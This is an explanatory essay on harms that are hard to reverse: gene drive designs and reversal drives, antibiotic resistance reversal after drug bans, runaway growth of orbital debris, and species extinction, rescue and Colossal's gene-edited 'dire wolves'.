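A split drive separates the gene for the cutting protein from the part that copies itself. Only half of a carrier's offspring inherit the cutting gene, so it becomes rarer as the mosquitoes breed with wild ones, and the copying stops. A daisy-chain drive uses a longer series of elements. The first causes the cell to copy the second, and the second causes it to copy the third, but nothing copies the first. When the first dies out, the second begins to disappear too.

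Other designs spread only if they are common to begin with. *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that lives inside insects, already works this way. When an infected male mates with an uninfected female, her eggs die, which gives infected females an advantage once enough males carry the bacterium. Suppose infection reduces a female's number of young by 20%. An uninfected female loses the same share when 20% of males are infected, so the bacterium spreads above that level and declines below it. A few escaped mosquitoes would not start an invasion, and people could reverse a release by adding enough uninfected mosquitoes.

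*Wolbachia* also makes mosquitoes worse at transmitting dengue. In 2011 Australian researchers released about 300,000 mosquitoes carrying the bacterium in two communities near Cairns, and within months nearly all the local mosquitoes of that species carried it. One of the communities was Gordonvale, where the cane toads had first been released. A later trial in the Indonesian city of Yogyakarta found 77% fewer dengue cases in treated areas than in untreated ones.

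All these designs lose some of the advantage of a self-spreading drive, because people have to release many more insects, perhaps more than once. Their safety also depends on the parts staying separate, and a rare rearrangement of DNA could in principle join them. The Gene Drive Network reports that researchers at a University of York laboratory hope to have a local drive against dengue mosquitoes ready for possible field tests within ten years.

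### Why a reversal drive would not restore the original

Scientists have proposed countering a harmful drive with a second one that cuts and replaces the first. The second drive could remove the harmful trait and restore a working version of the gene. But as *Gene drives as a new quality in GMO releases* explains, the CRISPR machinery would remain in the population, so the species would not regain its original DNA.

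The first drive would also have left resistant mutations behind, and the second would not reverse ecological changes that had occurred in the meantime. If a suppression drive had already eliminated the population, there would be no animals left to carry the second drive. The second drive also might not eliminate the first. Michael Vella and colleagues modelled several countermeasures in 2017 and found that some left both drives and the ordinary gene circulating together.

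Stopping a gene drive is easier than removing it from a population. In 2021 Chrysanthi Taxiarchi and colleagues took cages where a suppression drive was spreading and added mosquitoes with a gene that blocks the drive's cutting protein. The populations survived, but the mosquitoes still carried engineered genes.

Even so, a successful reversal might make the harm recoverable, because a mosquito with a few inactive foreign genes may behave just like its ancestors. People who object to engineered genes in wild species, whatever their effect, would still count the change as permanent.

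### The case for release

Malaria kills more than 600,000 people a year, most of them African children under five. Bed nets, insecticides and drugs have saved millions of lives, but mosquitoes are becoming resistant to the insecticides and parasites to the drugs. Donors have also cut funding. The Gene Drive Network, which supports gene drive research, argues that spending more on existing tools is unlikely to end the disease on its own.

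A gene drive against malaria could reach villages that health workers rarely visit. It would protect people who have no bed net or clinic, without requiring anyone to change their habits. It might also keep working for years at little further cost. Countries that had nearly eliminated malaria could use it in the last areas where the disease spreads. Its supporters expect it to supplement other measures.

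The ecological risk is probably smaller than it was for toads or wolfsnails. A drive passes from parent to offspring, so it would stay largely within one species and others that interbreed with it. Of about 3,500 mosquito species, only a handful transmit most of Africa's malaria. Tilly Collins and colleagues reviewed what eats the main one, *Anopheles gambiae*, and found no predator that depends on it. But they could not rule out some effects, such as another disease carrier taking its place.

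If a gene drive could prevent one malaria death in five, each year of delay would mean about 120,000 more deaths. But gene drives are less ready than Rosen suggests in *Mosquitoes are a choice* (2026), which argues that people already have the technology to eradicate mosquito-borne disease and lack only the courage to use it. Researchers still have a good deal to learn, and they can learn much of it without releasing a self-spreading drive.

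### Trials and rules

Nobody has yet released an engineered gene drive into the wild. In June 2026 the Gene Drive Network did not expect anyone to propose a field trial for at least five years. Nation's *Gene drive mosquitoes set for 2029 release to fight malaria* reported that Transmission Zero, a programme led by Tanzanian, Swiss and British institutions, aimed to begin trials sooner, by 2030.

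Transmission Zero plans to test the antimalarial modification and the gene drive separately. *Gene-drive-capable mosquitoes suppress patient-derived malaria in Tanzania* (2026) describes modified mosquitoes that strongly inhibited malaria parasites taken from infected children. The mosquitoes were made and kept in a secure laboratory in Tanzania. They pass on the modification at a high rate only if they also inherit the cutting protein from a second strain. According to Imperial College London's *Mosquito modification programme aiming to eliminate malaria receives US$15m*, the first field trials would use the modification without the drive and could start in early 2027.

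International rules mostly leave the decision to release gene drives to individual countries. Members of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity agreed in 2018 to take a precautionary approach to gene drives, and the convention's *Synthetic biology* decision calls for research and analysis before anyone considers a release. The United States is not a member of the convention. In 2024 governments welcomed voluntary guidance on assessing the risks. *Biosafety Protocol's guidance on LMOs containing engineered gene drives welcomed* (Sirinathsinghji and Lim, 2024) reports objections that the guidance is not cautious enough and that some of the experts may have had conflicts of interest. Mosquitoes cross borders, so a country that approves a release may also spread the gene drive to neighbours that would have refused it.

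In October 2025, members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) rejected a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species, explicitly including gene drives, by a single vote, according to Beyond GM's *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025). IUCN's members include governments, conservation groups and Indigenous peoples' organisations. They then adopted a policy of judging each proposal case by case, with 88% of the vote, according to Revive & Restore's *Innovation Wins* (2025). The policy does not bind governments, and IUCN (2025) says it neither supports nor opposes the technology.

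Permission for a release can be withdrawn quickly, as happened in Burkina Faso. Target Malaria, an international research consortium, had worked there since 2012 and released sterile modified mosquitoes in 2019. In July 2025 it obtained permits for another release, and the local communities agreed. On 11 August its researchers released about 16,000 male mosquitoes that carried no gene drive but whose offspring would be almost all male.

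A week later police raided the consortium's partner institute and sealed its laboratories, as Kupferschmidt (2025) reported in *After 'humiliating' raid, Burkina Faso halts 'gene drive' project to fight malaria*. On 22 August the government ended the whole project. A local coalition had strongly criticised the release, according to APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project*. Researchers killed the mosquitoes in their laboratory, and the government sent a team to spray the village with insecticide.

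The government could reverse its decision because these mosquitoes could not spread their modification through the wild population. Any that survived the spraying would have left fewer modified descendants over time. If they had carried a self-spreading drive, a week's delay might have been too long, and spraying one village would have worked only if it killed almost every carrier before any reached another village.

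## Harms that renew themselves: antibiotic resistance and orbital debris

Released toads and gene drives spread because animals breed. Bacteria also reproduce, and those that survive an antibiotic pass on the genes that protected them. Fragments of broken satellites can multiply too, because a fragment that smashes a satellite creates many more. Even after people stop adding to them, resistant bacteria and orbital debris can keep increasing if new bacteria or fragments appear faster than old ones disappear.

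### Why resistance might fade without the drug

An antibiotic kills sensitive bacteria and leaves resistant ones to multiply. When people stop using it, resistance often becomes a disadvantage. For example, a mutation that keeps a drug from blocking a bacterium's protein-making machinery may also slow that machinery. The resistant bacteria then grow more slowly than sensitive ones, which biologists call a fitness cost.

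A simple model shows how much depends on the size of that cost. If $p$ is the share of bacteria that are resistant, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = ub - c,$$

where time $t$ runs in generations, $u$ is the share of bacteria that meet the drug, $b$ is the advantage that resistance gives those bacteria, and $c$ is its cost. Resistance declines only if $c$ is larger than $ub$. If people stop using the drug altogether, the resistant share takes about $4.6/c$ generations to fall from 50% to 1%.

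| Cost per generation | Generations to fall from 50% to 1% | Time at one generation a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46 | Under 7 weeks |
| 1% | 460 | 15 months |
| 0.1% | 4,600 | 13 years |
| None | Never | Never |

Cutting antibiotic use without ending it may not reverse resistance. Suppose a drug gives resistant bacteria an average advantage of 3% per generation, and doctors then prescribe 97% less of it. The advantage shrinks to 0.09%. Resistance declines if it otherwise puts bacteria at a 1% disadvantage per generation, but keeps spreading if that disadvantage is only 0.05%.

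### Why it often persists

Some forms of resistance barely slow bacteria's growth. Others slow it at first, but the effect later disappears. *Limits to compensatory adaptation and the persistence of antibiotic resistance* describes a classic experiment in which Schrag and Perrot grew streptomycin-resistant *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, without streptomycin. The bacteria stayed resistant, though the researchers had expected the resistance to fade. Further mutations, which biologists call compensatory mutations, had restored the bacteria's growth.

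Compensation does not always preserve resistance. In *Rapid decline of bacterial drug-resistance in an antibiotic-free environment through phenotypic reversion* (2019), Dunai, Spohn and colleagues found that resistance in *E. coli* with several resistance mutations frequently declined within 480 generations without antibiotics.

Resistance genes can also persist because they are linked to other resistance genes. Many sit on plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria copy and pass to one another. If a plasmid carries resistance genes for four drugs, using any one of the drugs favours bacteria with all four genes. Giving up one drug then does little to reduce resistance to it while doctors and farmers continue to use the others.

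### Sulfonamides in Britain

Sulfonamides were among the first effective drugs against bacterial infections. British doctors wrote around 3 million prescriptions for them in 1991 but only 77,000 in 1999, according to *Drug resistance reversal* (Pennings, 2026). Regulators had restricted the main sulfonamide medicine in 1995 because of its side effects.

Virve Enne and colleagues compared *E. coli* from patients at a London hospital and found that about 40% of the samples from 1991 were resistant, as were 46% of those from 1999. A follow-up in 2004 found little change.

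Linked genes are a plausible explanation. *Genomic Microbial Epidemiology Is Needed to Comprehend the Global Problem* reports that sulfonamide resistance genes often occur alongside genes for resistance to ampicillin, streptomycin and trimethoprim. Pennings adds that the resistance may not have put the bacteria at a disadvantage, and that vets continued to use sulfonamides. Nobody has established which of these mattered most.

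A Swedish trial was similarly discouraging. One county cut its use of trimethoprim by about 85% for two years, while a neighbouring county did not. Resistance fell slightly in the first county and rose slightly in the second. Two years may have been too short, since resistance that reduces bacterial fitness by 0.01% would hardly have changed in that time.

### Colistin in China

Doctors use colistin against infections that other drugs cannot treat. Chinese farmers fed it to pigs and poultry to make them grow faster. In 2015 scientists reported that bacteria in China were passing a colistin resistance gene, *mcr-1*, to one another on plasmids. The Chinese government banned colistin as a feed additive from the end of April 2017.

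| What researchers tested | Before the ban | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from pig farms with *mcr-1* | 81% | 23% |
| Pork with *mcr-1* | 52% | 29% |
| Soil and water around slaughterhouses with *mcr-1* | 49% | 27% |
| *E. coli* from people resistant to colistin | 19% | 5% |
| People in hospitals carrying bacteria with *mcr-1* | 14% | 6% |

The first three rows come from *Antimicrobial resistance interventions in the animal sector*, the fourth from *Reversion is most likely under high mutation supply*, and the last from *Clinical Impact of Colistin Banning in Food Animal on mcr-1-Positive Enterobacteriaceae*. None of these comparisons had a control group without the ban, and in one study of pigs resistance had already begun to fall in 2016. But resistance declined in animals, food and people. *Carriage and Transmission of mcr-1 in Salmonella Typhimurium* also found a sharp drop in *mcr-1*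 after 2017 in *Salmonella* from patients in Guangdong.

The recovery was incomplete. Among *E. coli* from Chinese poultry, the share with *mcr-1* fell from just under a fifth to about an eighth, according to figures in *Mobile Colistin Resistance (mcr) Gene-Containing Organisms in Poultry Sector*. The gene also persisted on some pig farms, and *Insights on the effects of antimicrobial and heavy metal usage* suggests that linked resistance genes may be why. If farmers started using colistin again, *mcr-1* could spread without having to evolve again.

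### Other reversals

Denmark banned avoparcin, an antibiotic used to promote growth in farm animals, in 1995. Resistance to it in one species of gut bacteria from chickens fell from about 75% to 20% within two years, and later settled below 5%. Finnish doctors cut their use of macrolides, a family of antibiotics that includes erythromycin, by about half in the 1990s. Resistance in the bacteria that cause strep throat fell from a peak of 19% in 1993 to 8.6% by 1996.

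The most complete reversal of drug resistance occurred in the malaria parasite. Malawi stopped using the drug chloroquine in 1993, when most parasites there were resistant, and within about ten years resistance had nearly vanished. A few sensitive parasites had survived, and the change came from their descendants displacing the resistant ones, not from resistant parasites mutating back. In parts of South-East Asia, chloroquine resistance remains very common, and researchers don't know why.

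Limiting the spread of resistant bacteria can reduce resistance even if antibiotic use doesn't fall. New York had a serious outbreak of drug-resistant tuberculosis in the early 1990s. The city hired staff to watch patients take their full course of medicine, and it improved infection control in hospitals and jails. Resistant cases then fell faster than other cases. American veterans' hospitals reduced the resistant share of *Staphylococcus aureus* infections from 58% to 45% between 2007 and 2019, partly through better hand washing and isolation of patients.

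Pennings collected these examples to show that resistance can be reversed, and she warns that failures may go unpublished, so the examples cannot show how often reversal works. They do suggest that a near-total ban on a drug has a good chance of reversing resistance if resistant strains are at a disadvantage when the drug is absent, and that a partial cut in use is much less reliable.

### Deaths and new drugs

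A large international study in the *Lancet* in 2024 estimated that antibiotic resistance directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021, meaning that those people would have lived if ordinary drugs could have treated their infections. Resistant infections played some part in 4.71 million deaths. The study forecast 1.91 million direct deaths a year by 2050, mostly because populations are ageing. Among children under five, deaths from resistance had more than halved since 1990 because fewer of them caught serious infections.

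New drugs can make resistance less harmful without removing it. The World Health Organization counted 90 antibacterial treatments in clinical trials in 2025, down from 97 two years earlier, and considered only 15 of the 90 innovative. Doctors keep good new antibiotics in reserve to give bacteria less chance to adapt to them, so manufacturers make few sales. The American company Achaogen won approval for an antibiotic in 2018 and went bankrupt the following year.

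AI has made promising molecules easier to find. In 2020 Jonathan Stokes and colleagues trained a model on about 2,300 molecules and used it to search a library of existing compounds. The search found halicin, once a candidate diabetes drug, which cured mice of infections with highly resistant bacteria. In 2025 Aarti Krishnan and colleagues used AI to design new molecules and screened more than 36 million candidates by computer. Two of the resulting compounds worked in mice, one against gonorrhoea and the other against resistant *Staphylococcus aureus*. Someone still has to pay for human trials, and then for a drug that doctors will use as little as possible. Bacteria can still evolve resistance to a drug designed by AI.

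### How debris makes more debris

Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais of NASA predicted in *Collision frequency of artificial satellites* (1978) that collisions between satellites would create a belt of debris around the Earth. Each collision would produce fragments that made further collisions more likely. Kessler wrote in *The Kessler Syndrome* (2009) that doubling the number of satellites and old rocket stages doubles the debris from explosions but quadruples the debris from collisions, because there are twice as many objects and each has twice as many others to hit.

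Air drag works in the opposite direction. Even hundreds of kilometres up there is a trace of atmosphere, which slows fragments until they fall and burn up. A simplified version of the balance is

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = kaN^2 + kbNF - \frac{F}{\tau}.$$

$F$ is the number of fragments heavy enough to destroy a satellite, $N$ is the number of intact satellites and rocket stages, and $k$ is the number of such fragments each break-up produces. The constant $a$ gives the rate at which intact objects hit one another, and $b$ gives the rate at which fragments hit intact objects. Drag removes a fragment after an average of $\tau$ years.

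A fragment therefore creates $R = kbN\tau$ new ones, on average, before it falls. If $R$ is below 1 and operators replace every satellite they lose, the number of fragments levels off at

$$F = \frac{kaN^2\tau}{1-R}.$$

If $R$ is 1 or more, the number of fragments never levels off. When $R is just below 1, small changes have large effects. For example, if $R$ is 0.9, adding 10% more satellites raises it to 0.99 and eventually multiplies the number of fragments by about twelve.

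Researchers call an orbit "unstable" if the number of fragments in it will rise and then level off, and "runaway" if the number will keep rising for as long as people maintain the number of intact objects. Neither term implies that the growth is fast. Kessler complained that popular accounts described a process that takes decades or centuries as taking days or months.

### Why altitude matters

Drag weakens so quickly with height that $\tau$ varies enormously. In 1985 the United States destroyed one of its own satellites at 525 km in a weapons test. *Critical Number of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit* (Lewis and Kessler, 2025) reports that all 285 catalogued fragments had fallen within about 15 years. Many fragments from break-ups near 800 km will stay up for decades or centuries. Above 1,000 km, NASA expects debris to remain for a thousand years or more.

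The two worst break-ups happened in this region, where debris stays in orbit for a long time. In January 2007 China destroyed its defunct weather satellite Fengyun-1C at 860 km in a weapons test, creating more than 3,000 fragments large enough to track. In February 2009 a working American communications satellite, Iridium 33, hit a dead Russian one, Cosmos 2251, at about 780 km. The collision, at more than 11 km a second, produced over 2,000 trackable fragments. *Space Sustainability* (2026) notes that the debris spread to altitudes between 200 and 1,700 km.

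Russia destroyed a heavier satellite in 2021, but at an altitude of only about 485 km, and much of the debris fell out of orbit the following year. A weapons test at 860 km does far more lasting damage than one at 485 km, even if both seem equally reckless at the time.

Lewis and Kessler used these events and laboratory tests to estimate how many fragments from a typical break-up could destroy another satellite of the same size. The median was 112. At 10 km a second, a fragment of about 0.7 kg is enough to break up an 850 kg satellite.

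### Removing five large objects a year

J.-C. Liou and Nicholas Johnson of NASA simulated in 2006 what would happen in low orbit, the region below 2,000 km, if nobody launched anything after 2004. Until about 2055, new collision fragments roughly replaced the debris that fell out of orbit, and then the total began to grow. Kessler, Johnson and colleagues (2010) explain that the growth was worst between 900 and 1,000 km, where about 500 intact objects orbited, above a runaway threshold of about 400. Drag and collisions would eventually bring the number of intact objects below the threshold, but the number of fragments kept increasing throughout the 200-year simulation.

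Stopping launches would therefore not have been enough. Liou and Johnson ranked intact objects by their mass multiplied by their chance of a collision. They found that removing the five highest-ranked objects each year would keep the number of catalogued objects from rising, as long as operators also disposed of 90% of new satellites and rocket stages within 25 years of their last use. Removing two a year was too few. Removing five a year for a century would take out 500 objects, far fewer than the tens of thousands of fragments they could become.

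No one has begun removing debris on that scale. In 2024 the Japanese company Astroscale flew a spacecraft to within about 15 metres of an abandoned rocket stage, but only to inspect it. The estimate of five removals a year also predates today's large satellite constellations, which provide services such as internet access.

### Orbit in 2026

The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) reported about 40,000 tracked objects in orbit, of which some 11,000 were working satellites. It estimated that more than 1.2 million pieces of debris were larger than 1 cm, big enough to do catastrophic damage. ESA (2026) counted more than 300 launches and 4,000 new satellites in 2025.

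ESA's simulations found that debris in low orbit would probably keep growing even without further launches. If current behaviour continues, collisions could cascade over the next few centuries, and the risk from debris would reach four times what ESA considers acceptable. That limit is partly a choice, because ESA based it on 2014 launch traffic combined with successful disposal of 90% of satellites.

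ESA attributes only 3% of the present risk to large constellations, despite their many satellites, compared with 65% to abandoned rocket stages and 30% to dead satellites. Many constellation satellites fly low enough to fall out of orbit within a few years, and working ones can avoid collisions. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Debris in Earth Orbit*, likewise names old, heavy objects as one of the main threats, along with unreliable disposal of new satellites and poor predictions of close approaches.

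Future constellations are more worrying. In 2026, companies applied to American regulators for approval of more than 1.2 million satellites. Lewis (2026), in *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations*, calculated that nine of 16 planned or existing constellations would create growing debris even in an otherwise empty orbit, and that for six of those nine the growth would have no limit. Lewis assumed that operators would dispose of about 99% of satellites properly and that collision avoidance would prevent 99% of break-ups, so the real outcome could be worse if either rate is lower.

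The result did not depend on size alone. A Starlink constellation of 15,000 satellites passed, but Eutelsat Next, with 528, did not. Blue Origin's Project Sunrise includes satellites at 1,800 km, where drag is so weak that Lewis put the runaway threshold at less than one satellite.

### Whether a cascade has begun

Lewis and Kessler concluded in 2025 that low orbit had passed the runaway threshold at nearly all altitudes between 520 and 1,000 km. Lewis has since written that this was probably too pessimistic, because the calculation assumed that no satellites could dodge. That criticism matters most around 550 km, where Starlink satellites are numerous, and much less near 900 km, where dead objects also exceeded the threshold in earlier models.

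ScienceAlert, a news site, reports that a runaway cascade has not started, while Kessler called the 2009 collision the first clear example of what the 1978 paper predicted. Both can be right, because an orbit can pass the threshold for a cascade long before collisions become its main source of debris. ESA finds that explosions and other break-ups still produce more fragments than collisions do.

The record of collisions is too short to confirm or rule out Kessler's forecast. In 2009 he estimated that catastrophic collisions between catalogued objects would occur about once every eight years, which implied roughly two more by the end of 2025. Nobody had reported another on the scale of the 2009 collision by then. But at that rate there was about a one-in-nine chance of seeing none, so their absence is only weak evidence against the forecast.

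Runaway growth in debris would not continue forever, because operators would eventually stop replacing the satellites they lost. *Stochastic Dynamics of Low Earth Orbit Near Full Capacity* (2026) presents conditions in which the loss of intact objects alone caps the number of fragments, but describes them as unlikely in real orbits. Even if the number of fragments stopped growing, there could be enough to make some altitudes too dangerous to use.

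### Renewal against removal

Antibiotics and low Earth orbit are shared resources that people damage by doing something useful. A patient gets the whole benefit of a course of antibiotics, while everyone bears a little of the added resistance. A satellite operator leaves most of the collision risk to others. Nobody wants to give up antibiotics or satellites, so the aim is to keep using them while ensuring that resistance and debris are removed faster than they renew themselves.

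| | Antibiotic resistance | Orbital debris |
|---|---|---|
| How it renews itself | Resistant bacteria multiply and share genes | Fragments break up intact objects |
| What removes it | Competition from sensitive bacteria | Air drag |
| When removal is weak | Resistance costs little, or other drugs favour it | The orbit is high |
| A case that recovered substantially | Colistin resistance in Chinese pigs | Fragments from the 1985 test at 525 km |
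| A case that persisted | Sulfonamide resistance in Britain | Fragments from the 2007 test at 860 km |

Both problems are therefore partly recoverable and partly permanent. Debris at 500 km is recoverable. Large objects at 900 km remain in orbit only because nobody has paid to bring them down, but the small fragments around them will stay there for at least a human lifetime because no one has a practical way to collect them.

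People can list the few hundred objects in orbit most likely to cause future debris and remove them one at a time, but nobody can find every resistant bacterium. Sensitive bacteria usually survive somewhere, though, and if resistance puts the others at a disadvantage, the sensitive ones can spread again without help, as the drug-sensitive malaria parasites did in Malawi. A dead rocket stage high above the atmosphere stays in orbit until somebody removes it or something hits it.

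## Species lost and species brought back

Malawi's drug-sensitive malaria parasites recovered from a few survivors, but a species that has lost its last breeding animals cannot recover this way. The California condor has recovered from 23 birds to more than 600. The passenger pigeon, once probably the most numerous bird in North America, went from billions to none in about half a century.

### The passenger pigeon and the great auk

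At least three billion passenger pigeons lived in the forests of eastern North America in the early nineteenth century. Native American hunters had killed them for centuries but took mostly the fat young birds and rarely the adults, according to Discover Wildlife's *Passenger pigeon extinction*.

The telegraph and the railway turned local hunting of passenger pigeons into a continental trade. In *The role of social media in wiping out passenger pigeons* (2014), the scientist David Blockstein explains that hunters learned by telegraph where a flock had settled. Thousands of them arrived by train and sent the birds back to the cities in barrels. One hunter shipped about three million birds from Michigan in 1878, according to Stanford University's *Passenger Pigeon*, and by 1889 there were none left in the state.

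Raids on nesting colonies may have harmed the pigeon population beyond the number of birds killed, because they also disrupted breeding. A pair usually raised one chick at a time, and hunters raided nearly every large colony for about two decades, so few young birds replaced the old ones. Loggers were also clearing the trees whose nuts the pigeons ate.

Market hunting ended when too few passenger pigeons were left for it to be profitable. The survivors did not recover. The species had relied on enormous flocks to overwhelm predators, and small flocks apparently could not raise enough young. This would be an extreme case of the Allee effect, which biologists also suspect in cod. Audubon's *Billions to none* quotes the biologist Paul Ehrlich as saying that people can drive a species to extinction without killing the last pair.

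Few people had expected the passenger pigeon to disappear. In 1857 a committee of the Ohio legislature decided that the bird was too prolific to need protection. Zoos and private owners kept a few small flocks, but these failed too, and the last known passenger pigeon died in the Cincinnati Zoo in 1914.

The great auk disappeared more slowly. Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Demographic reconstruction from ancient DNA supports rapid extinction of the great auk*, analysed DNA from 41 birds and found no sign that the species was in danger before intensive hunting began in the early sixteenth century. Their simulations suggest that hunting alone could have caused its extinction. European ships brought crews to the few islands where the auks nested, and the flightless birds laid only one egg a year.

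People noticed the auk's decline in time. George Cartwright, a trader in Labrador, warned in 1785 that the feather hunters would soon reduce the birds to almost nothing, but nobody stopped the hunters. Although scarcity had made pigeon hunting unprofitable, collectors paid more for the auk's skin and eggs as it became rare. The men who killed the last confirmed pair in 1844 were supplying a dealer.

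### Humpback whales and the California condor

Steam-powered boats, explosive harpoons and factory ships let whalers kill far more animals, as the railway had for pigeon hunters. Whalers killed more than 200,000 humpbacks in the Southern Hemisphere in the twentieth century. By the 1960s, perhaps 5,000 humpbacks were left worldwide.

The International Whaling Commission, through which governments regulate whaling, protected humpbacks in the Southern Hemisphere in 1963 and everywhere by 1966. Soviet fleets ignored its rules, killing more than 48,000 humpbacks in southern waters after the Second World War and reporting fewer than 3,000. Illegal whaling eventually declined too, and by then other products had replaced whale oil. Today there are about 135,000 humpbacks.

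In 2019, Alexandre Zerbini and colleagues estimated that the humpback population that breeds off Brazil had fallen from about 27,000 to 450 by the mid-1950s, then recovered to nearly 25,000. It grew by an average of about 6% a year during the recovery, without people breeding or feeding the whales. Other humpback populations have done less well. Fewer than a hundred humpbacks live in the Arabian Sea, and the North Pacific population fell by about a fifth between 2012 and 2021, after a marine heatwave reduced its food.

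The condor, a vulture with a three-metre wingspan, needed much more help. Only 23 were alive in 1982, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *California condor recovery*. Biologists wanted to catch the remaining wild birds and breed them in zoos. Some conservationists objected that this would end the species' life in the wild, and that protecting its habitat mattered more. After six of the last 15 wild condors disappeared in the winter of 1984–85, the government decided to capture the rest. Biologists caught the last one in 1987, when 27 condors were alive, including those in captivity.

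Condor releases began in 1992. At the end of 2025 there were 607 birds, 392 of them in the wild, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *California Condor Recovery Program 2025 Annual Population Status* (2026). The programme had cost more than $35 million by 2007.

| Species | Lowest number | Latest number | What decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger pigeon | 0 | 0 | Hunting stopped only when the flocks were too small to recover |
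| Great auk | 0 | 0 | People noticed the decline, but nobody stopped the killing |
| Humpback whale | About 5,000 | About 135,000 | Breeding groups survived in many oceans, and most whaling ended |
| California condor | 23 | 607 | Biologists caught every survivor, and governments and charities paid to breed them |

Both rescued species still had animals that could breed when people acted. Their other advantages could partly make up for one another. Saving the whales took little money once the killing stopped, while spending has kept condors alive even though people have not removed their main cause of death. People noticed the auk's decline, but this did not help because no one with the power to end the hunting did so.

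### How many extinctions people have prevented

Four famous species are too few to show how often rescues work. In *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?*, Bolam, Mair and colleagues (2021) looked at every bird and mammal species that was endangered, critically endangered or extinct in the wild at any time since 1993. They narrowed the list to species that had fallen below 250 mature animals, still faced threats and had received help. After experts on each species reviewed the evidence, 39 birds and 21 mammals remained.

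A panel of 28 people assessed the birds and another of 26 assessed the mammals. Each person estimated the chance that a species would have died out in the wild by 2020 if all conservation had stopped in 1993. They discussed their answers and could then revise them anonymously. Bolam and colleagues took the median estimate for each species. Their lower total includes species with a median of at least 90%, and their upper total includes those above 50%. Both totals also include nine species that were extinct in the wild during the period and survived only because people bred them.

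Conservation prevented an estimated 28 to 48 extinctions, 21–32 of birds and 7–16 of mammals. Fifteen other species died out or probably died out over the same period. Without conservation, about three to four times as many species would have died out.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without conservation work. The people who estimated it also wrote the study, and many of them work in conservation, so they may have overrated how much it helped. But they left out plants, fish, insects and species that were declining but not yet close to extinction.

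Some of the prevented extinctions may only have been postponed. The upper total includes the vaquita, a Mexican porpoise with six known survivors in 2018. Only 31% of the mammals and 53% of the birds on the final list had stable or growing populations. Bolam and colleagues did not know what each rescue had cost, so they could not tell whether more money would have saved the species that died out.

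### What a rescued species may have lost

A count of animals does not reveal how much genetic variety they have lost. If $N$ animals breed at random for $t$ generations, the share of the original variety expected to remain is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{2N}\right)^t.$$

A population that stays at ten breeding animals keeps 95% of its genetic variety after one generation but only 60% after ten. One that stays at fifty keeps 90% after ten. A population that grows quickly after a collapse can therefore keep most of its variety. Rare gene variants are more easily lost. A variant that makes up 1% of gene copies has an 82% chance of being absent from ten animals chosen at random. A harmful variant that happens to survive can become common. Among condors, a variant that kills chicks that inherit two copies reached about 9% of the copies of that gene.

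Animals also learn from one another. The Peregrine Fund's *New Wings Over Arizona* describes experienced condors showing newly released ones where to find food and sleep safely. The earliest captive-bred birds had no such teachers, and some landed on power lines or approached people. Keepers now use dummy poles that give a mild shock to teach young birds to avoid the real ones.

A species can lose learned behaviour before it dies out. Ross Crates and colleagues reported in 2021 that about 12% of male regent honeyeaters, a rare Australian songbird, sang only the songs of other species. They had apparently grown up with too few adult males to copy. Breeding more honeyeaters will not restore the species' own song unless young birds can hear it.

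Condors also still depend on people. From 2023 to 2025, about 17 chicks a year left their nests in the wild, while about 34 wild condors a year died, not counting deaths from a bird flu outbreak. The population grew because zoos released about 43 birds each year. Without those releases, it would shrink by almost 5% a year and halve in about 15 years.

Lead causes half of the condor deaths with a known cause. Condors swallow fragments of lead ammunition when they feed on animals that hunters have shot. If nobody used it, condor births and deaths would roughly balance. California has banned lead ammunition for all hunting since 2019, but lead still killed five condors there in 2025. The Peregrine Fund, which breeds and releases condors, warns in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that progress "unravels" without breeding, field teams and action against threats. It calls a change in federal funding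 in 2026 a critical turning point.

### Snails that survived in zoos

Several species of *Partula* tree snail survived only because they were kept in captivity. Biologists collected some from Moorea before the rosy wolfsnail ate the rest. Zoos in Europe and North America bred their descendants for decades, and a species' entire population could fit in a few small plastic boxes.

The captive snail colonies were fragile. The last *Partula turgida* died in London Zoo in 1996 after a parasite infected the colony, and the last *Partula faba* died in Edinburgh in 2016. But other species multiplied, and in 2015 zoos began returning them to French Polynesia. Keepers mark each snail with a dot of paint before its release. In 2024 researchers on Moorea found unmarked adults of *Partula tohiveana*, which must have been born in the wild.

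Zoos could do this only because someone had collected the snails in time. Most of the lost species have no captive population, and it is too late to start one.

### The "dire wolves"

Colossal Biosciences says it can reverse extinction by editing the genes of living animals. In April 2025 it announced the birth of three dire wolves, a species that died out more than 10,000 years ago. The company had read the species' genome from a tooth and an ear bone. It then made 20 edits to 14 genes in gray wolf cells, put the DNA into egg cells and implanted the embryos in dogs. Only 15 of the edits copied dire wolf DNA, while the other five used variants already known to give gray wolves pale coats.

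Gray wolves and dire wolves share about 99.5% of their DNA, but a geneticist points out in Live Science's *'Our animals are gray wolves'* that this leaves some 12 million differences. Colossal changed about 20 of them. Most of the differences probably have little effect, so the gap is smaller than these numbers suggest, but nobody knows which differences matter.

Beth Shapiro, Colossal's chief scientist, has called the animals "grey wolves with 20 edits", but the company still maintains that they are dire wolves. It argues that biologists have no single definition of a species, and that the conservation union IUCN, in its guidelines, asks for a working equivalent of the lost animal rather than an exact replica.

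The IUCN SSC Canid Specialist Group disagrees. Its *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025) concludes that the animals are neither dire wolves nor adequate substitutes under those guidelines. The group found no evidence that they differ physically from gray wolves in the way Colossal describes, and the mammoths and giant sloths that dire wolves hunted are extinct. In *Colossal Biosciences continues to tout its faux “dire wolves”* (2026), the biologist Jerry Coyne objects to judging species by appearance at all, arguing that a breeder could then make a dire wolf by selecting large white dogs.

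The critics have the better case, because a working equivalent would have to do what dire wolves did in the wild, and Colossal has no plans to release these animals.

On 1 December 2026 Colossal announced two more pups, made from a second gray wolf. Both source wolves were male, so all five animals carry male chromosomes. One developed as a female but has no working ovaries, and the pack cannot yet breed naturally, according to National Geographic's *What a New Litter of ‘Dire Wolves’ Reveals* (2026). Colossal wants to use female wolves next. Its chief animal officer says DNA from 50 wolves would be ideal for a breeding population.

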